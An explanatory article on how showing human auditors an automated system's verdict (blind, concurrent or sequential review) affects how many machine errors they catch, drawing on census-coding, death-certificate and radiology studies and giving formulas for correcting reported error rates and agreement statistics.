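# Blinding human auditors to automated verdicts: concurrent and sequential review designs and their power to catch machine errors

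## What is a human audit of automated verdicts, and what does the reviewer see?

In a human audit of automated verdicts, people rejudge some of the cases that a machine has already judged. The machine may be software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays, or a language model that grades another model's answers. Organisations use these audits when a machine handles more cases than their staff could read and they still need to know how often it is wrong. The result depends a good deal on what the reviewer sees while judging, especially whether that includes the machine's verdict.

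Suppose a company has collected 10,000 answers from its customer service chatbot, too many for people to read. The company writes a marking guide and has a second language model use it to label every answer "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Each label is an automated verdict. The company then pays people to read 500 answers drawn at random, which are the audit sample.

A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in two ways: the model can pass a bad answer or fail a good one. Suppose the model passes 8,000 answers, of which 600 are bad, and fails 2,000, of which 400 are good. It has given 1,000 wrong verdicts out of 10,000, yet its pass rate of 80 percent is close to the true share of acceptable answers, 78 percent, because the 400 wrong fails cancel 400 of the wrong passes. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, distinguished gross errors (here 1,000) from the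 net errors that remain in a table of totals (here 200). He was writing about clerks who turn census answers into numerical codes for occupation and industry. In his example, a health researcher who pulls every miner and stone-cutter out of a census file gets some people who are neither and misses the miners who were given the wrong code. The chatbot company will have the same trouble if it collects the 2,000 failed answers to study what went wrong, since one in five of them is good.

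The machine error rate, p, is a gross rate, the share of automated verdicts that are wrong (here 10 percent). Measuring it requires a definition of "wrong". Lyberg assumed that every case has a true code, conceded that experts often disagree about it, and suggested using the code chosen by a majority of three or more experts. He also judged a code only against the information the coder had. If a dentist writes "brain surgeon" on the form, a clerk who enters the code for brain surgeon has made no coding error. Similarly, a model that grades correctly from an incomplete transcript has made no grading error, though the company may well want to know that the transcript was incomplete.

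### The reviewer's own mistakes

Reviewers also make mistakes. The miss rate, m, is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer accepts, and the catch rate is 1 − m. The false-charge rate, f, is the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer reports as wrong. The counts below are invented and describe a sample that happens to contain exactly 10 percent wrong verdicts.

| | Reviewer accepts the verdict | Reviewer reports it as wrong | Total |
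|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict is wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Verdict is correct | 441 | 9 | 450 |
| Total | 461 | 39 | 500 |

Here m is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent, and f is 9 out of 450, or 2 percent. The company sees only the bottom row, which shows that the reviewer disputed 39 verdicts, or 7.8 percent. It cannot tell that the reviewer missed 20 errors or that 9 of the disputes were unfounded. To fill in the inner cells, it needs a better source of truth. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, had experts recode death certificates that clerks at the US National Center for Health Statistics had already coded and checked. They counted "errors not charged" and "errors incorrectly charged", which are older names for the reviewer's two kinds of mistake.

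### Measuring the machine and correcting its verdicts

The company may want to use its 500 readings to estimate p, so it can decide whether to go on using the model. It may also want to correct wrong verdicts, because a customer is waiting on each one. Lyberg drew this distinction between evaluation, which compares the clerks' codes with those of experts to produce an error rate, and verification, which decides whether a particular code stands.

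The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar distinction for medical software. In *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), it asks makers to report a device's standalone performance, meaning how well the device marks abnormalities with no clinician involved. It treats how well clinicians do when they use the device as a separate matter.

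The reviewer's mistakes in the table of counts affect the estimate and the corrections differently. In the estimate, they partly cancel out: the 20 misses lower the reported figure and the 9 false charges raise it, so the audit undercounts by 11 errors. In the corrections, they add up. If the company reverses all 39 disputed verdicts, it repairs 30, spoils 9 and leaves 20 errors untouched, so the sample still holds 29 wrong verdicts. A reviewer who disputed 20 correct verdicts instead of 9 would have reported the true rate of 10 percent exactly, but would have left 40 errors in the sample.

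Showing the reviewer the model's verdict can therefore leave fewer errors in the corrected sample but also reduce the number of machine errors caught. Suppose the reviewer in the table saw the model's verdicts and caught 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Without seeing them, the same person might catch 40 but also dispute 36 correct verdicts, because the marking guide is fiddly and the model applies it more consistently. Reversing all 76 disputed verdicts would then leave 46 errors in the sample, compared with 29 when the reviewer saw the verdicts.

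Adjudication, a further judgment that settles each disagreement, changes these results. If the adjudicator is always right, 10 errors remain when the reviewer works without the verdict, and the company can confirm an error rate of 8 percent. When the reviewer sees the verdict, 20 errors remain and the confirmed rate is 6 percent. Working without the verdict gives the better result but requires 76 adjudications instead of 39.

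The two jobs also call for different samples. Reviewing a random 500 of 10,000 verdicts repairs little, since even a perfect reviewer would fix only about 50 of the 1,000 wrong ones. For repairs, reviewers should check the verdicts most likely to be wrong, such as those the model gave with low confidence. A sample chosen that way makes the machine look worse than it is, so anyone estimating p should avoid it or at least correct for it afterwards. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a companion guidance on testing devices with clinicians, allows makers to add difficult images to a test set but advises against picking images by how the device performed on them.

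An estimated error rate can still lead to corrections. Harris and French describe how, at the National Center for Health Statistics in the 1970s, two further clerks independently coded a 10-percent sample from each lot of 2,000 to 4,000 death certificates. If the original clerk's error rate was above 5 percent, a fourth clerk recoded the whole lot. Under an earlier procedure at the same office, a checker could replace a code that she found acceptable but not ideal, and she did not charge the original clerk with an error for it. Counting all changed codes as errors would therefore have overstated the error rate.

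*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers both to monitor the system for anomalies and unexpected performance and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in a particular situation. For certain biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The rule does not specify whether either person should first study the images without knowing which match the system proposed.

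### Blind, concurrent and sequential review on the screen

In a **blind review**, the reviewer sees the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the marking guide, but not the model's verdict or anything that would reveal it, such as a confidence score or a queue sorted into passes and fails. The reviewer marks each answer "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and software later compares that label with the stored verdict. The reviewer never judges the verdict itself, so a reported error is a mismatch between two labels. A mismatch does not show which label is right, so a company that wants corrections needs a further rule or an adjudicator.

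In a **concurrent review**, the same screen also shows the verdict from the start, for example "Model's verdict: acceptable". The reviewer may still choose a label, or may instead click "confirm" or "change". The log again holds one judgment, but the reviewer formed it with the verdict in view, so the log doesn't show what the reviewer would have decided without it.

The added line can show more than a label. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Radiologists in the concurrent arm saw the AI's confidence for every finding beside the image, with a red triangle next to each finding rated at 60 percent or more.

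In a **sequential review**, the reviewer first reads the answer and records a judgment without seeing the model's verdict, as in a blind review. The verdict then appears, and the reviewer may keep or revise the judgment. In the other arm of the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists saw the confidence scores and triangles only after making provisional diagnoses and clicking a button.

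This design yields two judgments for each answer, and they can differ. Suppose the model has passed a bad answer. The reviewer marks it "not acceptable", then sees the model's "acceptable" and switches. The first judgment caught the error, but a log that keeps only the final one will show agreement, leaving the company with the same kind of data as a concurrent review. If the company keeps both judgments, it can compute m and f separately for those made before and after the reviewer saw the verdict, provided it has some standard of truth to compute them against.

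Reviewers in a sequential design know during their first judgment that the machine's verdict is coming and that they will get another try, so that judgment is not equivalent to a blind one. The FDA warns that a reader in this position may "undercall" the unaided reading, reporting fewer abnormalities than they otherwise would, which makes the device look more helpful than it is. One remedy it suggests is to randomly select some cases that will have no machine output, and to tell the reader which ones only after the first reading is complete.

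### Names in other fields

Survey statisticians, radiologists and researchers who study AI advice developed these designs largely for their own purposes, and each group uses its own terms for them.

| | Survey coding | Radiology | Experiments with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Independent verification | Conventional or unaided reading | Person working alone |
| Concurrent review | Dependent verification | Concurrent reading | One-step workflow |
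| Sequential review | No set term | Second reading | Two-step workflow |

The matches are close but not exact. In dependent verification, as Lyberg defines it, a checker inspects the code that a clerk has assigned and changes it only if it seems wrong. That first code usually comes from a person, not a machine. In independent verification, one or more other clerks code the case without seeing the first code, and a rule such as "the majority wins" determines which code goes into the file. Lyberg uses "sequential" for a different design, in which two clerks code each case and a third steps in only when they disagree.

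The term "second reader" causes more confusion, because it usually refers to the machine. In *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) use it for an AI system that the radiologist switches on after reading the scan, and "concurrent reader" for one whose results are available during the reading. They also describe AI as a "first reader", where the radiologist checks only what the AI has found, and note that no such system was licensed for clinical use at the time. Double reading, in which two clinicians interpret the same image, is a separate practice that does not involve a machine.

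### Anchoring and automation bias

Arguments about these designs often refer to anchoring, the psychological term for the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a value seen or stated first. The likely anchor in a concurrent review is the model's verdict, but in a sequential review it can be the reviewer's own first judgment, which the reviewer may then keep even when the model is right.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. Anchoring can also occur without a machine, as when a clerk anchors on another clerk's code. Automation bias can affect a reviewer whether the verdict is shown from the start or only at the second step of a sequential review. Either bias would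 raise the miss rate when the reviewer can see the verdict.

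## How much can an audit miss when reviewers accept wrong verdicts?

The reported error rate, r, is the share of sampled verdicts that the reviewer calls wrong. In terms of the machine error rate p, the miss rate m and the false-charge rate f, it is the sum of the wrong verdicts that the reviewer catches and the correct ones that the reviewer disputes:

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

With the chatbot company's figures (p = 10 percent, m = 40 percent, f = 2 percent), the two parts are 6 and 1.8 percent, which add up to the 7.8 percent the company saw. Engineers who inspect factory goods use the same formula with different symbols. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, call the result the "apparent fraction" of defective items.

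The reported error rate falls below the true one when misses outnumber false charges (pm > (1 − p)f). The two are equal at p = f/(m + f), which is 4.8 percent for this reviewer. The audit therefore overstates the error rate of a model that is wrong less often than that and understates it for a model that is wrong more often.

Reviewers who can see the verdict may have a high m and a very low f. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, a 1984 paper on the US National Center for Health Statistics, reported miss rates as high as 70 percent among clerks who checked codes with the first clerk's entry in view, and almost no false charges. With f at zero the formula shrinks to r = p(1 − m), which gives these reported rates:

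| True error rate (p) | m = 0 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1.4% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 6% |

An audit would report the same 10 percent error rate whether the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time and the reviewer catches every error, or the machine is wrong 20 percent of the time and the reviewer misses half the errors. Apart from sampling error, the reported rate is therefore only a lower bound on p, the machine's true error rate, and the company cannot tell from its own counts how much higher p is.

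A few false charges also distort comparisons between machines. At m = 0.7 and f = 0.02, a machine with a 10 percent error rate has a reported rate of 4.8 percent, and one with a 20 percent error rate has a reported rate of 7.6 percent. The second machine's reported rate is only about 1.6 times the first's, although its true error rate is twice as high.

### Passing a bad batch

Many audits end in a decision rather than an estimate. In acceptance sampling, an office checks n cases from a batch, accepts the batch if the checker finds no more than c errors, and otherwise sends the whole batch back. The probability of acceptance is the binomial sum

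P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) · rᵏ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. Plotted against the true error rate, this probability forms the plan's operating characteristic curve, which shows how well the plan separates good batches from bad ones. Textbook curves put p where r stands here, which assumes a perfect checker. International standards such as ISO 2859 traditionally make the same assumption, as Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, point out.

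Harris drew two curves for a plan that checks 90 cases and accepts the batch if reviewers find at most 7 errors. One curve assumes a reviewer who catches every error, and the other assumes a reviewer who misses half of them. At a true error rate of 14 percent, the first reviewer accepts the batch with probability 0.053 and the second with probability 0.706. The rest of the table comes from the binomial sum, and both columns assume that reviewers never mark a correct verdict as an error.

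| True error rate | Accepted if the checker misses nothing | Accepted if the checker misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.972 | 0.9995 |
| 6% | 0.828 | 0.994 |
| 10% | 0.311 | 0.919 |
| 14% | 0.053 | 0.706 |

Up to a 4 percent error rate, the two checkers hardly differ, because both pass nearly every batch. They differ more on the bad batches that the plan is meant to stop. A checker who misses half the errors passes a batch with 14 percent errors as often as a perfect checker passes one with 7 percent, so the imperfect checker's curve is the perfect checker's curve stretched to twice its width. Maisano and colleagues describe the general effect of such inspection errors as a flattening of the curve.

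Enlarging the sample, the usual remedy for an unreliable audit, makes things worse here. Suppose the plan is ten times larger, with 900 cases and at most 70 errors allowed. A perfect checker then passes the batch with 14 percent errors less than once in ten million tries, but a checker who misses half the errors passes it with probability 0.836, up from 0.706. With 9,000 cases and at most 700 errors allowed, that checker's probability of passing it rises to 0.998.

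The reason is that the limit is 7.8 percent (7 out of 90) and this checker finds errors in 7 percent of cases on average. In a small sample, chance sometimes pushes the count over the limit and the office rejects the batch. In a large sample, this rarely happens. In general, when f is zero, a checker with miss rate m raises the plan's limit on the true error rate from c/n to (c/n)/(1 − m). For a checker that misses half the errors, the limit becomes 15.6 percent, and no sample size will make the plan reliably reject a batch with a lower error rate.

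A stricter limit partly compensates for missed errors. Harris's office had earlier used a plan that allowed at most 45 errors in 900 cases. With a perfect checker, a batch with a 10 percent error rate has almost no chance of passing this plan, compared with about 30 percent under the smaller plan. A checker who misses half the errors would pass that batch about 54 percent of the time. The same checker would reject most batches with a 14 percent error rate, because missing half the errors raises the effective limit from 5 to 10 percent. But an office needs to know m to choose the right limit.

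The budget will not reveal that reviewers are accepting wrong verdicts. Khan and Duffuaa modelled a plan that samples 150 items from a lot of 4,000 and allows 5 defects. When the inspector missed 15 percent of defects, more defective items reached customers, but total inspections fell because fewer lots failed and needed a full check. An office whose checkers accept wrong codes will likewise spend less on recoding.

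### Rare errors

When errors are rare, an auditor first wants to know whether the sample will turn up any. With f = 0, the chance that the reviewer reports at least one error in n cases is 1 − (1 − p(1 − m))ⁿ. If the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, a reviewer who misses nothing needs 299 cases for a 95 percent chance of reporting an error. One who misses half the errors needs 598, and one who misses 70 percent needs 998.

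Auditors also use this calculation in reverse. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 299 cases, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If the reviewer misses 70 percent of errors, the same result rules out only rates above about 3.3 percent, and if the miss rate is unknown, it can't rule out any error rate.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model used as the reviewer of conversations handled by automated transaction agents. It detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and on one batch it reported no failures. The paper argues that someone who has only that result "cannot bound the true rate at all" without independent human data.

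Reviewers can also spoil the test by reporting errors in correct verdicts. If they do this for 1 percent of correct verdicts (f = 1 percent), a reviewer will probably report at least one error in 299 cases even if the machine made none, so the first reported error is weak evidence of a machine error until someone confirms it.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the company knows m and f, it can undo the damage on average. Solving the formula for p gives

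p = (r − f)/(1 − m − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for screening tests. In the chatbot audit, subtracting 2 percent from 7.8 percent leaves 5.8 percent, and dividing by 0.58 gives the true 10 percent. The correction applies only to the estimate and cannot show which of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

The company will rarely know m exactly. It may have an estimate from a trial in which it planted known errors among the cases, and that estimate carries its own sampling error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of a corrected rate. In their setting the imperfect reviewer is a language model and people supply the truth, but the algebra is the same for an imperfect person:

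Var(p) ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + p² · m(1 − m)/k₁ + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/k₀] / (1 − m − f)²

Here k₁ is the number of known wrong verdicts used to estimate m, and k₀ is the number of known correct verdicts used to estimate f.

Suppose a reviewer reports 25 errors in 500 cases, f is zero, and m is 0.5. The corrected rate is 10 percent. The formula gives these approximate 95 percent margins:

| Cases audited | How the company knows m | Corrected rate |
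|---|---|---|
| 500 | Exactly | 10% ± 3.8 points |
| 500 | From 100 known errors | 10% ± 4.3 points |
| 500 | From 20 known errors | 10% ± 5.8 points |
| 5,000 | From 20 known errors | 10% ± 4.5 points |

Testing the reviewer on 80 more known errors narrows the interval slightly more than reading ten times as many cases. The second term of the formula does not contain n, so a bigger audit cannot shrink it.

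The most serious problem is the correction's denominator, 1 − m − f. As m + f approaches 1, the reviewer disputes wrong and correct verdicts at nearly the same rate, so the reported figure hardly depends on p. With m = 0.9 and f = 0.05, each percentage point of noise in r becomes 20 points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable here and that intervals can widen sharply. The corrected rate can even be impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether items recommended by other models were really in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the two rates used in the correction was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

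Resampling is another way to account for the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a language model that judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The model had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a new set of papers and a new pair of accuracy rates consistent with those counts, then applied the correction. They took the interval from the spread of the 10,000 results.

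These intervals don't account for the possibility that m was measured on the wrong kind of case. The accuracy rates in that work came from pairs that included an AI review, and the paper describes applying them to pairs of human reviews as plausible but untested. An audit faces a similar risk if the known errors used to test the reviewer are easier to spot than the machine's real ones. A company that measured m as 0.3 when it was really 0.7 would correct a reported error rate of 3 percent to 4.3 percent, when the true rate was 10 percent.

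### Agreement that rises without the machine improving

Many teams don't report an error rate at all, and instead measure how well people and the machine agree. According to Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, studies that check language models against human labels typically rely on accuracy, F1 scores, correlation and kappa statistics. Cohen's kappa is the commonest of the last group. It compares the observed agreement, A, with the agreement E that two raters would reach if each assigned labels independently at their usual rates:

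κ = (A − E)/(1 − E)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose a model judges 500 chatbot answers, passing 400, of which 30 are bad, and failing 100, of which 20 are good. A reviewer who makes no mistakes agrees with 450 of the 500 verdicts, so observed agreement (A) is 0.90. The model passes 80 percent of answers and the reviewer 78 percent, so the agreement expected by chance (E) is 0.668 and kappa is 0.70. If the reviewer instead sees the verdicts and accepts half of the wrong ones of each kind, agreement rises to 0.95 and kappa to 0.85, even though the model has still made 50 errors. If the reviewer accepts 70 percent of the wrong verdicts, kappa rises to 0.91.

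Kappa's adjustment for chance does not correct for reviewers copying the model's verdicts. It removes the agreement that would arise if the reviewer ignored the model and happened to pass a similar share of answers. Copying adds agreement on cases where the two would otherwise have differed, which kappa counts as agreement beyond chance.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked 410 crowdworkers to mark which themes appeared in excerpts from recorded community conversations, with five people per excerpt. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. GPT-4's average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels) was 0.47 against the majority labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who saw its suggestions. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unassisted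 labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

These themes were open to interpretation, so the suggestions could have helped people notice things they had overlooked, which would make part of the rise genuine. An earlier experiment on grammar gives some evidence against that explanation, at least for trained annotators. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), five experienced students built three answer keys for the same 360 sentences. They made one by reviewing a person's analysis and each of the other two by reviewing the output of a different parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate. The students did not know where an analysis had come from.

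The two parsers were about equally accurate when measured against the human-based key, with 82.3 and 82.1 percent of words fully correct. Each scored higher against the key made from its own output, the first at 89.2 percent and the second at 87.9 percent. The first parser's apparent error rate fell from 17.7 to 10.8 percent, and researchers could make either parser score higher than the other by choosing the key made from its output. When a student who had not worked on a sentence ranked the conflicting answers without knowing their source, the student preferred the human-based answer in 57 to 64 percent of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. Reviewers who started from a parser's output had let through errors that they might have avoided by starting from a person's analysis.

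Adding reviewers may not reveal that they are accepting wrong verdicts. Schroeder and colleagues note that showing several annotators the same suggestions also raises agreement among them. In their experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people also applied was 8 percent when they worked alone and 38 percent when the screen highlighted the labels in advance. Majority voting can even increase the share of errors missed. If three reviewers each independently miss 70 percent of wrong verdicts, the majority misses 78 percent.

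### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

The chatbot company may also want to know what share of all its answers is really acceptable. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the machine's labels on every answer with the human labels on the audit sample. In its simplest form, it takes the machine's pass rate over all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels in the audit sample:

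estimate = machine's rate on all cases + (human rate − machine's rate) in the audit sample

The machine passes 80 percent of all the answers. In the sample above, it also passes 80 percent, while a reviewer who makes no mistakes passes 78 percent, so the estimate is 80 − 2 = 78 percent, which is correct. The method's confidence intervals remain valid however bad the machine's labels are, provided the human labels are correct. In a footnote, Lee and colleagues state the corresponding assumption for their own correction, treating human evaluation as the ground truth. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that even an expert cannot supply the true label if the text lacks information that the definition requires.

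A reviewer who copies the machine breaks the assumption in an awkward direction. The bracket in the formula is the only part that can correct the machine, and copying pulls it towards zero. The following estimates assume no false charges and the same miss rate for wrong passes and wrong fails:

| Wrong verdicts the reviewer accepts | Estimated share of acceptable answers | Approximate 95% margin |
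|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | ± 2.8 points |
| Half | 79.0% | ± 2.0 points |
| 70 percent | 79.4% | ± 1.5 points |
| All | 80.0% | 0 |

The margin of error narrows as the estimate gets worse, because the method treats fewer disagreements as evidence that the machine's verdicts need less correction. If a reviewer accepts every verdict, the estimate equals the machine's own figure, with no apparent uncertainty. The bias in this table is small only because the machine's wrong passes and wrong fails mostly cancel out. If all 1,000 errors had been bad answers that the machine passed, a reviewer who missed 70 percent of them would leave the estimate 7 points too high.

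Reviewers' errors do more harm when researchers study relationships, such as whether acceptable answers are more common for some customers than others. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 cases with an automated score for each and two fallible human labels on a tenth of them. They estimated a regression slope whose true value was 1. A standard correction that treated the majority human label as truth gave slopes that were far too low. In every scenario, none of its 95 percent confidence intervals from 1,000 runs contained the true value. The same method did better at estimating a simple share of cases, but its intervals contained the true share only 43 to 82 percent of the time.

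The coders in that simulation never saw the automated score. Their mistakes overlapped with the machine's only because some cases were hard for both, and this overlap was enough to make the majority vote fail. Showing reviewers the verdict would add a direct cause of overlap, because they could accept the machine's mistakes.

Chew and Williams restored interval coverage to nearly 95 percent by sending a random sample of the audited cases to an expert, whose labels they assumed were correct. The sampling can favour cases on which the coders disagree, but it must also give cases on which they agree some chance of selection, because some of the agreed labels are wrong.

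## What did statistical offices find when checkers could see the first answer?

Long before machines did this work, clerks at statistical offices turned large volumes of census answers and death certificates into numerical codes. In dependent verification, a second clerk, the verifier, checked each code with the first clerk's entry in view. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several offices gathered evidence that this check missed many errors. Because people assigned the original codes, the figures below don't estimate how often checkers miss machine errors, though some of the reasons for the misses apply to machine verdicts too.

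The US Census Bureau tried an alternative for its 1960 census. Three clerks coded the same cases without seeing one another's work, and the bureau took the majority's code as correct. Fasteau, Ingram and Minton described that census's coding checks in a 1964 paper, and Minton wrote about the checkers' own mistakes in *Inspection and Correction Error in Data Processing* (1969).

The figures Harris reported, a miss rate of up to 70 percent with almost no false charges, came from studies at several offices, including the Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics. Harris and French put the usual miss rate at 30 to 70 percent, depending on how hard the coding was. Dependent verification worked better for items that need little judgment, such as age, sex and place of birth, than for medical conditions.

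### The 1965 Swedish census

Statistics Sweden had more or less taken dependent verification for granted. According to Lyberg, nobody proposed an alternative when the office planned the coding of its 1965 census. In 1967, after learning of the American results, the office tested its own system.

The evaluators drew a sample of census forms that verifiers had already checked, from a part of the census covering about 70 percent of the population. Three especially skilled coders coded each form again, independently. If at least two of them chose the same code, it became the standard of truth, and an expert decided the cases where all three differed. The evaluators compared this standard with the clerk's original code and with the code that stood after verification. Lyberg gives the counts for an easy variable and a hard one in one of the four subsamples:

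| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the code | 1 | 3 |
| Cases where the skilled coders all agreed | 1,147 of 1,152 | 475 of 553 |
| Wrong codes before verification | 19 | 80 |
| Wrong codes after verification | 9 | 53 |
| Reduction | 53% | 34% |

The clerks had made mistakes in nearly 15 percent of the industry codes, and two-thirds as many errors remained after the verifiers had finished. That fraction only approximates the share of errors the verifiers missed, because the remaining errors include any wrong codes they replaced with other wrong codes and any correct codes they made wrong. If there were no such cases, an auditor who counted the verifiers' changes would have reported an error rate of about 5 percent, a third of the real rate.

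Lyberg thought the results probably made dependent verification look worse than it was. When two skilled coders chose one code and the third agreed with the clerk, the evaluators still counted the clerk's code as an error. The skilled coders disagreed among themselves on 14 percent of the industry cases, so some of the 53 remaining errors may have been defensible choices. Even so, verification fell far short of removing all the errors, and Statistics Sweden often assumed, as a rule of thumb, that verifiers leave 50 percent of wrong codes unchanged.

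Lyberg concluded that offices could reduce errors by having their stronger clerks code and their weaker clerks verify, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Suppose the stronger clerks miscode 10 percent of cases, the weaker clerks miscode 20 percent, and either group catches half of the errors it checks. The usual arrangement leaves 10 percent of the codes wrong, and the swap leaves 5 percent. Lyberg considered the catch rate stable enough for the swap to be worthwhile, but he found that managers resisted it.

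In the 1965 census, verification cost more than a fifth as much as the original coding. Lyberg did not think the money was wasted, because clerks take more care when they know someone will check their work. Independent verification cost still more and took longer, so the office did not use it throughout the 1970 census, but by 1986 it had largely replaced dependent verification.

### Why verifiers let wrong codes stand

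Harris and French mention two common explanations. Verifiers give the first clerk the benefit of the doubt in questionable cases, and changing a code takes more time and work than leaving it.

Conditions at the National Center for Health Statistics made the second problem worse. The center had used three independent coders for its 1970 death certificates but went back to dependent verification for the 1973 data to save time. Verifiers at the time knew that almost nobody would review their work. They had to retype only the records they changed, so agreeing with the first coder was the quickest way to earn the significant cash awards the office paid for above-average output.

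The center returned to three independent coders for the 1974 data, and the reported error rate rose from 2.5 to 3.2 percent, although the staff and coding instructions were virtually the same. Some of that rise is probably due to the looser rule used in 1973, which let verifiers improve an acceptable code without counting an error against the first clerk.

These incentives would work the same way if a machine had supplied the first code. A reviewer who can confirm a verdict with one click but must write a justification to change it also has a reason to agree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that people evaluating AI-generated suggestions accepted more mistakes when correcting them took more effort.

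Verifiers may give a program less benefit of the doubt than a colleague, or more if the program has a good reputation. These census and death-certificate studies did not vary the source of the first code, so they did not test this. The center's 26 or so coders also varied in skill and presumably made varied mistakes, whereas a single model can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. A reviewer might learn to recognise that mistake, or might share the misreading and never notice. It would therefore be unsafe to use the coding studies' 50 or 70 percent as the miss rate m in an audit of a model.

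### Six coders for every death certificate

Harris and French wanted to know which method of checking came closest to the clerks' true error rate. They took 30 of the 472 work lots the center had processed between July 1974 and March 1975. From each lot, they used the 10-percent sample the center had already drawn for quality control. These samples contained 8,973 death certificates with about 27,700 codes for medical conditions.

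Six people coded every certificate. Three had done so before the study began, namely the original clerk and the two others who coded the sample independently. The researchers then added:

- a verifier who saw the original clerk's codes, as in dependent verification
- an expert who saw the codes of the original clerk and one of the two sample coders
- an expert who saw nobody else's codes.

The researchers first treated the blind expert's codes as correct, which gave the original clerks an error rate of 5.37 percent. Because the expert could also make mistakes, they then counted a disagreement as her error when at least three of the four non-expert coders agreed on a different code. This lowered the rate to 4.27 percent, their best estimate. That figure may be slightly low, because one of the four non-expert coders was the verifier, who had seen the original clerk's code and could have copied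 it. Harris and French acknowledged that they could not measure how accurate the adjustment was.

| Method | Error rate as first measured | Error rate used in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert (best estimate of the truth) | 5.37% | 4.27% |
| Three coders working independently | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Dependent verification | 4.24% | 3.67% |
| Expert settling differences between two coders | 3.05% | 3.05% |

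Every method's estimate was too low, but dependent verification did far better than the researchers had expected from earlier studies. Its estimate was almost exactly right as first measured.

The verifiers' error count was close to the true total because two kinds of mistake happened to nearly cancel. The original clerks had made 1,180 errors, of which the verifiers caught 811 and missed 369, or 31 percent. The verifiers also wrongly charged the clerks with 357 errors, which brought their count to 1,168. Without those false charges, they would have reported an error rate of about 2.9 percent.

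These verifiers wrongly marked about 1.35 percent of the correct codes as errors. Those false charges offset the errors they missed only when the true error rate is near 4 percent. If the clerks had been wrong 10 percent of the time, the same verifiers would have reported an error rate of about 8 percent.

Harris and French offered two explanations for the unusually high number of false charges. The verifiers knew that they were working on a special project and that researchers would analyse the results closely. They also did not have to meet the production targets that had rewarded speed in 1973. They therefore had more reason to look for errors, and apparently marked some correct work as wrong.

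The other explanation is that the study had not followed the 1973 rule on acceptable codes, as the researchers discovered only after the fieldwork. Verifiers could enter only one set of codes, and a computer program counted every difference as the clerk's error. Experts could list several acceptable sets, so the researchers estimated the effect from the work of the expert who had seen two earlier codings. In 156 instances, the clerk's code differed from her preferred choice but matched one of her alternatives. Subtracting 156 from the 1,168 errors counted against clerks using the verifiers' codes gave the 3.67 percent in the table.

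Harris and French doubted that an office could reproduce this performance day to day. The verifiers would have to be among the best coders, know that someone would review their work, and be free of time pressure. But an office usually chooses dependent verification because it is short of time, and reviewing the verifiers uses up the labour that dependent verification was meant to save. The best coders would also be more useful as the original coders of the certificates, as Lyberg argued too.

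### Why independent coders also fell short

The three original coders never saw one another's work, yet their system reported an error rate of 3.75 percent, about half a percentage point below the best estimate. The majority rule explains much of the gap. If the original clerk and one of the other coders choose the same wrong code, the system records an error for the third coder, who was right, and none for the other two. If all three choose the same wrong code, it records no error.

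Lyberg repeats an example from Harris of how coders who work independently, without influencing each other, can still make the same mistake for the same reason. One instruction tells coders to enter 111 for a certain diagnosis, and a later one tells them to change it to 123 if a second diagnosis also appears. When both diagnoses appear, two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will both enter 111 and outvote a colleague who read on and entered 123.

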